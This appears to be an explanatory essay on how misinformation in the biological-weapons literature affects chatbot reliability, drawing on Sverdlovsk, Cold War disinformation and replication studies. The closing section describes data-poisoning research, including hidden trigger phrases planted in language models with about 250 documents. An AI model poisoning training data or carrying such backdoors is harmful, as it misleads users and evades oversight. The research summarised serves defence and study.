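# Can chatbots give reliable guidance on biological weapons when the literature contains misinformation?

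## What would make a chatbot's answer about biological weapons reliable, and for whom?

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm or kill people, animals or plants. According to *Biological Weapons*, a reference page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, they generally consist of an agent and a means of delivering it, and their possible uses include warfare, assassination and the destruction of crops. The public record about them is poor. Governments have concealed programmes and made false accusations, intelligence services have disagreed, and some of the relevant science does not replicate. Chatbots learn from that record. Almost a billion people now use AI systems of this general kind in daily life, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 independent experts.

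How far someone should rely on a chatbot's answer about biological weapons depends, more than with most subjects, on who is asking and why. The public is better off if a doctor gets a good answer and a would-be attacker gets a bad one.

### The weapons and the treaty

The main law on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It binds 189 states, and four more have only signed it, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article III forbids parties to pass them on or help anyone else make them, and Article IV requires each party to enforce the ban at home. A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Geneva Protocol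 of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons.

The Convention does not list forbidden organisms. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* explains that no purely scientific definition of prohibited items is possible, because the same material can be used to make vaccines or weapons (governments do keep indicative lists for export control). Knowledge and materials that have both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual-use. The Convention deals with them through the general purpose criterion, a test of what the material is for. UNDRR's *Biological Agents*, an entry from the UN's disaster-risk office, credits this test with keeping the ban comprehensive as science changes.

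*The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defends the intent-based definition but identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism. The treaty has no inspectorate whose findings could settle a dispute about who has, or had, such weapons.

States are negotiating over this now. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group has to send recommendations, including some on compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027, and that it had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks day by day, writes in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that delegates had settled almost all of the sub-paragraphs on what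 future verification discussions might cover. A careless summary could easily misreport this agreement on what to discuss as agreement on verification itself.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Developers build it on a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict and produce text. The model first learns from its pretraining data, which is mostly web pages, books and papers. Whenever it makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Over billions or trillions of examples, this gives the model a broad base of information. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and put it inside a product with a chat window, content filters and often web access.

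Working from its weights alone, a model produces the words that its training makes likely, with no document to check them against. Products with web access add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model. For example, a model whose pretraining data end in 2025 has no information about the August session in Geneva, and can describe the state of the talks only if retrieval finds a recent page.

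A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that its sources do not support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, most experts agree that current systems cannot yet produce text free of false statements with very high reliability. Retrieval can reduce hallucination by giving the model documents to work from, but it does much less about errors in those documents. For example, a model can repeat a false accusation from an old newspaper without hallucinating, because its summary matches the source.

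### Two kinds of question

Many people who ask about biological weapons want public facts, such as what a past programme did, whether an outbreak was deliberate, what the treaty requires, what an illness's symptoms are, or what to do in an emergency. Other questions are about how to make or use a weapon.

Even public facts can be hard to establish. UNODA points to false accusations in the twentieth century and warns that investigators of a suspicious outbreak would find it difficult to tell whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. A question about attribution may therefore have no settled answer. Still, most of the existing evidence is in documents, which a reader with time can compare.

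Much of the know-how is not written down. Scholars use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink (2023) distinguished three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that a person could explain but nobody has documented well. "Communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. He thought AI assistants might lower the barriers posed by weak and communal knowledge but do little to lower the somatic one.

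Whether that happens is measured by uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet. The comparison matters because a correct answer adds nothing if a search engine would have supplied it just as easily. Sandbrink expected some uplift on the grounds that a chatbot can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a non-expert and bring up points the user did not know to ask about. Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, made a similar argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, contrasting a single typed question with a search for scattered pieces, which would probably fail.

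Measuring uplift is hard, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 roundtable where more than 50 experts discussed the problem. Laboratory results depend on equipment, materials and tacit skill as well as information, and one participant observed that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The summary warns against assuming that impressive answers necessarily translate into real capability, or that today's obstacles will last.

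An error has opposite effects depending on who receives it.

| Who asks, and about what | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician, about the symptoms of an unusual illness | Quicker treatment and an early call to health authorities | Delay, or a false alarm |
| A journalist or teacher, about a past accusation | An account that readers and pupils can trust | An old falsehood finds a new audience |
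| An arms-control analyst, about an alleged treaty breach | Sound advice to a government | A false charge, or a missed breach |
| An attacker, about technical know-how | Possible uplift | Possible delay or failure |
| A scientist with a legitimate purpose, about technical know-how | Better medicine, safer work | Wasted work, or an accident |

A scientist and an attacker may ask a chatbot the same question, and the chatbot has little basis for telling them apart, so errors that might hinder the attacker would also reach the scientist. A wrong answer also might not hold the attacker back. Sandbrink worried that AI assistants could make a difficult laboratory task seem more achievable, so that more groups would try and one might succeed. He had helpful assistants in mind, but a confident wrong answer could plausibly encourage people in the same way.

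### Four properties of a reliable answer

In aviation and nuclear engineering, reliability means more than the everyday sense of being usually right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this stricter standard to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and reports that reliability improved only slightly over two years while capability rose rapidly. The tests used agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser), and none of the tasks concerned weapons, so the paper's definitions apply to biology better than its scores do. Four properties matter for answers about biological weapons.

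An answer is accurate if it is true. Asked when the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force, a chatbot should answer 1975, not 1972, the year it opened for signature. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer key, and keys can contain mistakes. One of the two task sets that Rabanser and colleagues used, a simulation of airline customer service, had errors in 24 of its 50 tasks. When they kept only the other 26, the models' accuracy rose and their confidence appeared better justified, because the faulty key had been marking confident right answers as wrong. When a field's literature contains misinformation, the key may also contain the same falsehood as the chatbot's answer, so a wrong answer is marked right. Average accuracy also hides how serious the errors are, since a wrong treaty date and wrong emergency advice each count as one error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*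 (2026), a survey of the field, describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic.

A chatbot is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues group answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about capital cities. It states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 35 right, which is a gap of 0.2. It states 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 30 right, so there is no gap. The weighted average gap is 0.1, and the score is 0.9.

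Calibration alone is not enough. If the same chatbot had stated 65% confidence on all 100 questions, it would have been perfectly calibrated with its 65 right answers, but the user would not have known which 35 to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

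A reliable answer should also report disagreement between sources honestly. Most reference works name the Nile as the world's longest river, but some researchers have measured the Amazon as longer, depending on where they place the source and the mouth. A chatbot that answers "the Nile" agrees with most of the books but omits a dispute that the reader would want to know about. The opposite fault is to present every eccentric claim as one side of a live debate. A good answer sets out the positions, who holds them and on what evidence. None of the twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose captures this, because each task counts only as a success or a failure. For questions about attribution, honest reporting of disagreement may be the property that matters most.

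A consistent chatbot gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. "How many states are party to the Convention?" and "How many countries does the Convention bind?" should both produce 189. To test something similar, Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task, divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording, and capped the result at 1. The models mostly handled broken tools well, but they varied substantially in how much superficial rewording affected them. The ratio can miss inconsistency, because a model that gets 80% right both times scores 1 even if it fails on different questions each time. A consistent chatbot could also be wrong, for example if it wrongly gave 1972 as the year the Convention entered into force in response to every wording.

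An attacker would benefit from these properties as much as a clinician would. Good calibration and discrimination, for example, would show any user which answers to distrust.

### Two claims

One claim is that errors in the literature make chatbots useless to attackers. Sandbrink made an early, partial version of this claim in 2023, when he wrote that chatbots might frustrate or mislead malicious users by hallucinating, though he expected hallucinations to disappear as developers improved their systems. The claim is true only if the errors concern points that matter for making a weapon and the user can't notice and correct them. It also assumes that attackers are held back by a lack of information. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it very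 hard to say whether knowledge is the barrier. If the barrier is instead skill, materials or motive, chatbots' mistakes do little to explain why attacks are rare.

The other claim is that bad literature makes chatbots unsafe for everyone else. In its favour, *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and it cites early evidence that people trust AI output without enough scrutiny. The risk depends largely on whether someone checks the answer before using it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. A clinician who calls a specialist before acting is much better protected from a wrong answer than a student who copies it into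 an essay. Chatbots should also be compared with what these people would otherwise consult, which may be a search engine that leads to the same bad sources.

Misinformation can make a chatbot's answers unreliable for some users but not others. A literature full of false accusations could badly mislead an arms-control analyst while having little effect on the technical papers, and so on the answers an attacker wants.

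## What false or disputed material does the literature contain?

The literature contains false denials as well as the false accusations that might mislead an arms-control analyst. Perhaps the best-documented case of either is a false denial about a 1979 disease outbreak in a Soviet city. It lasted more than a decade and persuaded one of the best-qualified independent experts in the West.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

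In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) in the Urals. Soviet doctors later reported 96 patients and 64 deaths. News reached the West through the Russian émigré press in Frankfurt, which published a vague report in October 1979 and a fuller one in January 1980. The second report blamed an explosion at a military site and claimed about a thousand deaths.

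In mid-March 1980 the US Embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. The Soviet foreign ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among farm animals, and that people had caught it from meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. The state news agency, TASS, repeated the account on 24 March in an article called "A Germ of Lying" and accused Washington of stoking the arms race. In May two prominent Moscow physicians gave the same account in a Soviet medical journal, without mentioning any deaths, and in September a legal journal described the prosecution of two people for selling the meat. By the end of 1980 a reader could have found the claim in four apparently separate places, all of which depended on the Soviet government.

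*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified records, includes a CIA report of October 1979 that found too little evidence to blame a weapons site. In a later memorandum, from about 1980, the CIA called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling". Satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979 had pointed to roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The Soviet doctors said the roadblocks were there to keep uninspected meat out.

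The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist and long-standing campaigner against biological weapons, to examine its evidence on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He was sceptical, partly because most of the intelligence was second-hand. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. Meselson met the Soviet physicians in Moscow in August 1986. In April 1988, three Moscow doctors presented their case, with autopsy photographs, to more than 200 scientists, doctors and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and asked for an objective review of the American one. He told a Senate hearing much the same in 1989. CIA analysts had meanwhile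 written a secret report, dated May 1988 and subtitled "The Deception Continues".

The evidence available to Meselson helps explain his mistake. Most of the American evidence was classified, and the Soviet government did not let foreign investigators into Sverdlovsk. Much of what he was told was also true. Animals near the city had died of anthrax, and the health authorities had printed 20,000 leaflets warning residents about uninspected meat.

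The correction came in stages. A Soviet weekly, *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, blamed the military for the outbreak in August 1990. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused it, and he said so publicly in May. Soviet authorities had reportedly ordered autopsy results and other records destroyed in December 1990, but Russian pathologists had kept tissue samples. In 1993 Meselson reported that a new article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gave evidence that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores, not eaten them.

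Meselson's team worked in Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and August 1993, interviewing families, mapping where the victims had been and comparing the map with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by meat from scattered markets would not be expected to follow the wind. The animal deaths had made the Soviet explanation of tainted meat believable, but they also fitted the airborne explanation.

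The full list of authors, which appears in Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, includes Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians who had given Meselson the meat account in 1986, and Alexander Langmuir, who had moderated the Soviet presentations in 1988.

The study settled the source but left open whether the facility had been making weapons or doing defensive research, which the treaty allows. The denials continued. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry, told an interviewer that he had compared three explanations by computer, and that sabotage intended to discredit the institute had scored highest. According to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak Russia Didn't Want the World*, some Russian officials still hold to the meat story. The article is right about the cause but twice describes a biological programme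 or accident as chemical.

### Deception by governments

The denial about Sverdlovsk protected a much larger secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban while it was greatly expanding its offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Internal papers show that officials disagreed about how much to admit even to one another. In one that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has posted, two Communist Party staff members commented that a deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons in a draft he had circulated. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, had defected to Britain, and in May 1990 the British and American governments confronted Moscow with what he had told them. The Kremlin rebuffed them, according to History News Network's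 *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After President Nixon ended the US offensive programme in November 1969, the same operation used a double agent to claim that the programme continued in secret. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an opinion article, calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and adds that other US agencies knew nothing of it. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

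How much harm the operation did depends on whether Soviet leaders believed it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, think at least some did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their argument that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. They say only that the deception "may have led to" the wider expansion of that work. The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* suggests that the leaders were not deceived. It says the Soviet authorities saw the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly, but told their own scientists that it was a screen for the United States. Hoping for a monopoly makes sense only if they thought the Americans had stopped. Perhaps the scientists believed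 in a secret American programme and their leaders did not. Either way, a historian could now find sincere Soviet statements about a secret programme that the Americans had made up.

False accusations have an even longer history. A presentation by CISSM (2013), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, traces Soviet-bloc charges against the United States back to 1949 and counts more than 20 from Cuba alone. The most serious was the claim by the Soviet Union, China and North Korea that American forces had used germ weapons in the Korean War. Soviet Central Committee papers from April to June 1953 describe the charge as fraudulent. The papers became public in 1998, but the presentation wrongly gives the year as 1988. Some writers still defend the accusation, partly because the papers surfaced as handwritten copies. But a memoir published in China in 2013 by Wu Zhili, who had headed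 the Chinese forces' medical service in Korea, calls the affair a false alarm.

The last big Soviet disinformation campaign concerned AIDS. Thomas Boghardt's *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2009) traces it to an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper in July 1983, which claimed that the US military had created the disease in a laboratory. *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a weekly that later helped expose the Sverdlovsk story, took up the claim in October 1985. Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, made it look scientific. Senior Soviet scientists disowned the story in 1987, and in 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, acknowledged his service's part in it. Genetic studies have since shown that the main form of HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus and reached humans early in the twentieth century, long before anyone could engineer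 a virus.

The belief persisted after the Soviet campaign ended. In a survey of 500 Black Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn published in 2005, about a quarter agreed that a government laboratory had produced AIDS. The survey can't show how many of them got the idea from the Soviet campaign. American doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study, which gave people who knew about it a separate reason for suspicion.

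### Mistaken intelligence and disputed witnesses

During the same years as the AIDS campaign, the Reagan administration made a false charge of its own, which it apparently believed. It accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of attacking people with toxins in a substance that became known as yellow rain. A US intelligence estimate of February 1982 judged that this explanation best fit the evidence. Meselson and others then examined the samples and found that they were jungle bee droppings, full of pollen. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, wrote that Washington found this truth too humiliating ever to acknowledge.

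The yellow rain dispute helps to explain why Meselson distrusted the same agencies on Sverdlovsk. The editorial printed above his 1988 report dismissed both American charges as one pattern in a single paragraph, but it was right only about yellow rain. Readers who judge a claim by its source's past record, as most people have to, would have made the same mistake.

The most damaging error of this type came before the invasion of Iraq. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for producing biological agents. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. American analysts worked mainly from reports of German interviews with him. His story seemed plausible because Iraq had run a biological weapons programme before 1991 and lied about it until 1995.

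In May 2003 US agencies presented two captured trailers as proof of mobile weapons production. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, and it found no evidence of mobile weapons production. A presidential commission called Curveball a fabricator in 2005, and in 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied. The correction took two years and came long after the start of the war that the claim had helped to justify. It was still quicker than the corrections for Sverdlovsk or Korea, largely because the United States controlled Iraq and could search it.

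Defectors from the Soviet programme have a better but imperfect record. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its civilian arm who moved to the United States in 1992, described an effort larger than American officials had alleged. Scientists have questioned some of his claims about its most advanced projects, and David Willman reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in 2007 that specialists doubted several of his later assertions. Other sources support the central part of his account. Pasechnik had already described the programme from the inside, Yeltsin admitted that it existed, and Wampler and Blanton reproduce a 1992 State Department paper that drew on other former participants. It seems reasonable to accept what several witnesses independently say about the programme's scale, and to withhold judgement on projects that only Alibek described.

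### The accusations about Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States had been running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Chinese officials and some American broadcasters repeated the claim. Russia built it around the fact that the US Department of Defense had for years openly supported public-health and veterinary laboratories in Ukraine, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure Soviet-era weapons materials.

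According to CISSM, retired or serving generals from the old Soviet programme, including Yevstigneyev, had earlier revived the Cold War charges in the 1990s, and a new burst of accusations in 2013 concerned Georgia.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia then used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures to call a consultative meeting in Geneva, which ended that September without agreement, and to ask the Security Council in November to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

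This question is harder for a chatbot than Sverdlovsk because there is no investigation like the 1994 one to cite. A chatbot would be wrong to say that an inquiry cleared Ukraine, and would mislead readers by saying that experts are divided, since Russia's evidence persuaded few governments and the laboratories' public-health work had been public for years. An honest answer has to describe the vote and the evidence separately.

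### Exaggerated threats

Officials can overstate a danger without meaning to deceive. Leitenberg, who has spent much of his career documenting the Soviet programme, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that American officials and commentators had systematically exaggerated the risk from terrorists. In 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to dramatise the danger of a biological attack. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist who took the threat very seriously, criticised the performance and warned that exaggerating the power of such weapons might inspire terrorists to seek them.

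Some forecasts have also not come true. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No biological attack with mass casualties followed. Defenders of such warnings can fairly reply that likely events don't always happen, and that the warnings may have prompted precautions. They can also point out that official allegations in the 1980s about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which many scientists thought exaggerated, turned out to understate it.

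Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that claims of cheap, easy and simple mass-casualty weapons distort the picture, and that news headlines about AI have repeated the pattern. They reason that states and terrorist groups would have achieved more if the work were simple. They assessed what the language models of 2024 could add, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but their historical argument doesn't depend on the models. It also matters for anyone who learns about these weapons mainly from news stories and policy papers, which give far more space to worst-case scenarios than to failed attempts.

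### Science that does not hold up

Technical papers have problems that no state or agency planned. The best-known figures come from cancer biology, where *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (C. Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis, 2012) reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark findings and succeeded with six. Confidentiality agreements kept them from naming the papers, so nobody else could check Amgen's results.

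A later, open project, described in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the 193 was published in enough detail for the team to write a full protocol without asking the original authors, and about a third of those authors gave no help or never answered. The team finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the typical effect in the repeat was 85% smaller.

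A failed repeat does not prove the first result false, because the second laboratory may lack the first one's tacit knowledge. The figures also come from cancer research, and rates in microbiology could be better or worse. Still, the missing detail is a problem for any reader, human or machine, who has only the paper.

Journals retract some bad papers, but people who cite those papers often don't see the retraction notice. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction, so a reader of the others could take the finding as sound.

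The literature also includes preprints, which scientists post online before other scientists have reviewed them. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched for dual-use content in 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, using only their titles and abstracts. A keyword filter kept 2,361 of them, and a language model scored each of the 1,000 most recent three times on 17 criteria, from 0 to 5. The researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

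That is 23% of a sample already chosen for sensitive keywords. If the sample resembles the rest of the filtered set, and the filter missed nothing, it comes to about 1% of all the preprints. Even that estimate is uncertain. The model's repeated runs did not agree closely enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions, though they met the looser standard for exploratory work on eight. A second model gave the same group of papers a far lower average score, 0.19 against 1.16. Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check of the scores against human experts, and the names of several criteria differ between their chart of results and their table of reliability. The model did give almost no points to randomly chosen papers from outside the filtered set, so its scores do reflect a real difference between the two groups.

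The study measures whether sensitive detail is present, but no one has measured whether that detail is correct. Sharma and colleagues add that a flagged abstract does not show bad intent or a working capability.

Outside the journals, extremists have passed around amateur weapons manuals in print and online for decades. Analysts who have reviewed them, such as Anne Stenersen of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, have generally judged them unreliable. These reviews tend not to list the faults, since that could help readers correct them.

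### Which errors get corrected

That silence about the manuals is typical of technical claims about weapons, unlike nearly all the historical claims above. When historians learned who had lied about Korea or Sverdlovsk, they could publish the documents, names and maps without making anyone more dangerous. If a specialist spots a mistake in a technical claim about a weapon, a full correction would amount to instruction, and secrecy rules often forbid it anyway. Ordinary biology falls somewhere between, since it has a public system of corrections, but many authors overlook it.

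Public corrections do not always put an end to false claims. Yevstigneyev gave his interview four years after the *Science* study. Still, an analyst can find that study in an afternoon, and the public record on which language models are trained contains both the correction and the falsehood. But for many technical claims, there may be no published correction.

No public estimate exists of how much of the technical literature on biological weapons is wrong. Researchers can estimate how often cancer experiments fail to replicate because they can publish the results, but publishing the evidence for a comparable estimate here would reveal which claims about biological weapons are sound. Outsiders therefore can't check the error rate assumed by people who argue that the literature is too faulty to help an attacker, or by people who argue that it is accurate enough to be dangerous.

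## How does false material get into a chatbot's answer?

Nobody has published an error rate for the technical literature on biological weapons. Researchers can still study how errors get from a source into a chatbot's answer, and they do so with harmless errors, such as a wrong capital city or a made-up skin condition.

The results suggest that false material can get into a chatbot's answer by five routes, and one answer can involve several of them. The examples in this table are made up, and all concern the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak.

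| Route | How it might show in an answer |
|---|---|
| Repetition in the pretraining data | The answer gives the contaminated-meat account as plain fact, without a source, however the user words the question |
| Retrieval of a bad page | The answer cites a page for the meat account, and the page does make that claim |
| Conflict between what the model learned and what it retrieved | The answer blames the military facility but cites a page that blames the meat, or describes "conflicting reports" as if both accounts were equally strong |
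| Agreement with a user's false premise | The user asks why Soviet inspectors missed the infected meat, and the answer offers reasons |
| Invention where sources are thin | The answer gives a minor official's name that no search can find, and a second attempt gives a different name |

Only some of these errors are hallucinations in the strict sense, meaning statements that no source supports. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text in front of the model, from extrinsic ones, which contradict its training data or reality. A chatbot that retrieves the 1994 study of the outbreak and then attributes the outbreak to contaminated meat has made an intrinsic error. Anyone who opens the study will see that mistake, but opening a cited source doesn't help when the source itself is wrong.

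### Five reports or one

Suppose an analyst in 1980 has no idea whether contaminated meat caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, so she starts at even odds, 1 to 1. Then she reads a report that blames the meat. How much it should change her odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing such a report if the meat account is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the account is false. If the ratio is 3, she multiplies her odds by 3 to get 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

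If she reads four more reports, each by someone who investigated independently, she multiplies her odds by 3 each time. Her odds reach 243 to 1, so the meat account is 99.6% likely. But if the other four are copies of the first, and people copy false reports as readily as true ones, each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her odds stay at 3 to 1.

The Soviet statements of 1980 were nearly copies of one another, since they all depended on one government. Even a ratio of 3 may be too high, because a government hiding a weapons accident would also have blamed the meat.

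Treating copies as independent sources also weakens the effect of later corrections. Suppose the analyst sees the 1994 map of where the victims had been, and judges it 100 times more likely if the meat account is false than if it is true. Starting from odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the meat account, she ends at 3 to 100, or about 3%. If she had treated the copies as independent, she would end at 243 to 100 and still be 71% confident in the wrong account.

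Pretraining has no step that checks where a report came from. The algorithm penalises the model for each word it predicts badly and adds up the penalties over all the text. Suppose six documents contain the same sentence about the cause of the outbreak, but five end it with "meat" and one with "leak". If the model gives "meat" a probability of *p* and "leak" the rest, the total penalty for that word is −5 log *p* − log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 5/6, or 83%. The total is the same whether the five authors investigated separately or copied one press release.

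Developers usually delete duplicate documents before training. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its account of how developers prepare text. It catches exact copies more easily than paraphrases or translations. Models also learn from context, so one trained on enough history may learn that "Soviet officials claimed" often comes before something false.

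An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model repeats because its training text contains it. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested for these in *TruthfulQA* (2022), a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, perhaps because larger models learn more from their training text, including popular errors. These models predate ChatGPT, and developers have since worked hard to correct well-known myths.

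Retracted papers cause a similar problem, because most passages that cite them don't mention the retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable studies, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model was a small one from 2024, and a current chatbot with search might find the retraction notices.

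### Planting false text on purpose

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text where a model will learn from it. The false statements Soviet officials made in 1980 were not data poisoning, because they were not meant to influence a chatbot. Developers could also deliberately train their own models on false text as a safeguard, which is known as false-fact training.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. They replaced a small part of it with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Clinicians who didn't know which model had produced each output judged whether it could harm patients. When misinformation about vaccines made up 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words), harmful content increased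 by a modest 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, a review for clinicians, concludes that benchmark performance alone cannot be the main safety signal.

Poisoning can also plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on some unwanted behaviour. Without the phrase the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

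Models of every size tested produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ordinary text otherwise, when their training text included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this gave them no protection, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Anthropic limits the finding to simple triggers and low-stakes behaviour.

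The trigger phrase in such an experiment has little or no competition in the rest of the training text, so the result doesn't mean that 250 documents could make a chatbot assert any given falsehood. A false account of Sverdlovsk competes with every accurate account, so the proportion of false to true text probably matters much more. But a false account of a subject that few people have written about has little to compete with.

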